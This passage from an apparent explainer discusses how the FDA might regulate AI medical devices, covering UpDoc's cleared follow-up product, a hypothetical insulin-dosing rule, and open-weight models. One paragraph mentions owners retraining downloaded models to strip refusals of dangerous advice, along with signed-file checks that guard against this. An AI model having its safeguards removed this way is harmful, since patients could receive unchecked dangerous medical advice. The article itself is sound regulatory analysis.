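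Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that the focus on monitoring was welcome because current standards are looser than they should be. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, and says this is "not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not they are marketed for health. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, the autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) criticises the agency for not mentioning neurodivergent users at all. The FDA does propose to test performance across dialects, accents and literacy levels, and could add people who communicate in unusual ways.

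Lenz raises a more basic difficulty. A manufacturer normally derives its pass marks from a written specification of what the product must do, and the FDA has not discussed how to write one for a device with open-ended outputs. Avionics developers would recognise this as a missing top-level requirement. Without such a specification, a company could choose its benchmarks first and then describe the product to fit them.

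### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

One company, UpDoc, has avoided much of this by limiting what the language model does. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared, through the 510(k) route, an UpDoc product that uses AI to follow up patients between clinic visits. According to Innolitics, the language model talks with the patient, while fixed rules govern the medical decision and a clinician supervises.

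Innolitics counts this as the clearance of a language model function, which seems to contradict the health department's statement nine months later that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. Perhaps the FDA regards the model in UpDoc's product as an interface because it does not generate the medical decision. If so, preventing a model from generating the medical decision may also determine which rules apply to it.

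An invented insulin program shows what the division achieves. Each morning the patient says their glucose reading aloud, and the language model turns the speech into a number. A fixed rule then sets the dose:

- If the average of three mornings is above 130 mg/dL, add 2 units.
- If any reading is below 70, subtract 4 units.
- Never go above 40 units without a doctor's approval.

An engineer can trace each line of the dosing rule to a requirement and test it completely. A version number identifies the rule, and a monitor can enforce the 40-unit cap. This holds whichever language model the product uses, as long as the model cannot alter the rule or misreport the dose to the patient.

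The model can still cause harm in this limited role. If it records "one fifteen" as "one fifty" three mornings running, the rule adds 2 units that the patient does not need. The device could read the number back for confirmation or take it straight from the glucose meter. The manufacturer would also have to decide in advance what the device does if the patient mentions chest pain during the conversation. A patient who has been vomiting all night may need a different dose, but a fixed protocol will not adjust for that unless someone has written a rule for it.

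The same division would suit an offline device, since the rule needs almost no computing power and a small model can handle the speech. The evidence required before sale could then focus on the rule and on how often the model misrecognizes a spoken number, both of which are much easier to test than open-ended medical advice.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. This helps the maker of an offline device, which can keep the exact file for as long as the product is in service, much as avionics developers must be able to rebuild old software. No supplier can alter or withdraw that copy. The maker and the regulator can also test the file without the developer's permission, so they depend less on a voluntary master file. However, the parameters do not show what data the developer trained on.

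An owner with modest equipment and some skill can also train a downloaded model further, including to remove its refusals to give dangerous advice. A device maker can guard against this by making the product run only files it has signed, so that the owner of an infusion pump, for example, cannot easily install a different model. An ordinary tablet or a hobbyist's robot may have no such protection. A signature check also does not prevent changes to the instructions, notes or documents unless the maker protects those too.

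If a company builds a downloaded model into a powered wheelchair and the model proves dangerous, the company can recall the wheelchairs. It has their serial numbers and a legal duty to act, so it matters little that the model's developer has no list of users. If an owner installs the same model on a robot at home, no company has sold the combination. The developer can replace the file on its website with a corrected one, but it cannot find or change the copies that people already have. Modified copies may be circulating under other names, and a robot that stays offline would not receive a warning.

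Medical device law applies to an AI model when the model is given a medical purpose. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A company that adapts a downloaded model and sells it to diagnose skin cancer is therefore a device manufacturer, with the same duties that Cobbaert assigns to the laboratory that retrained its software for COVID-19 tests. A developer that publishes a general model and makes no medical claims is usually not a device manufacturer. If a patient loads that model onto a tablet and asks it how much insulin to take, no regulator has assessed the answer, and no manufacturer is required to check whether it was right.
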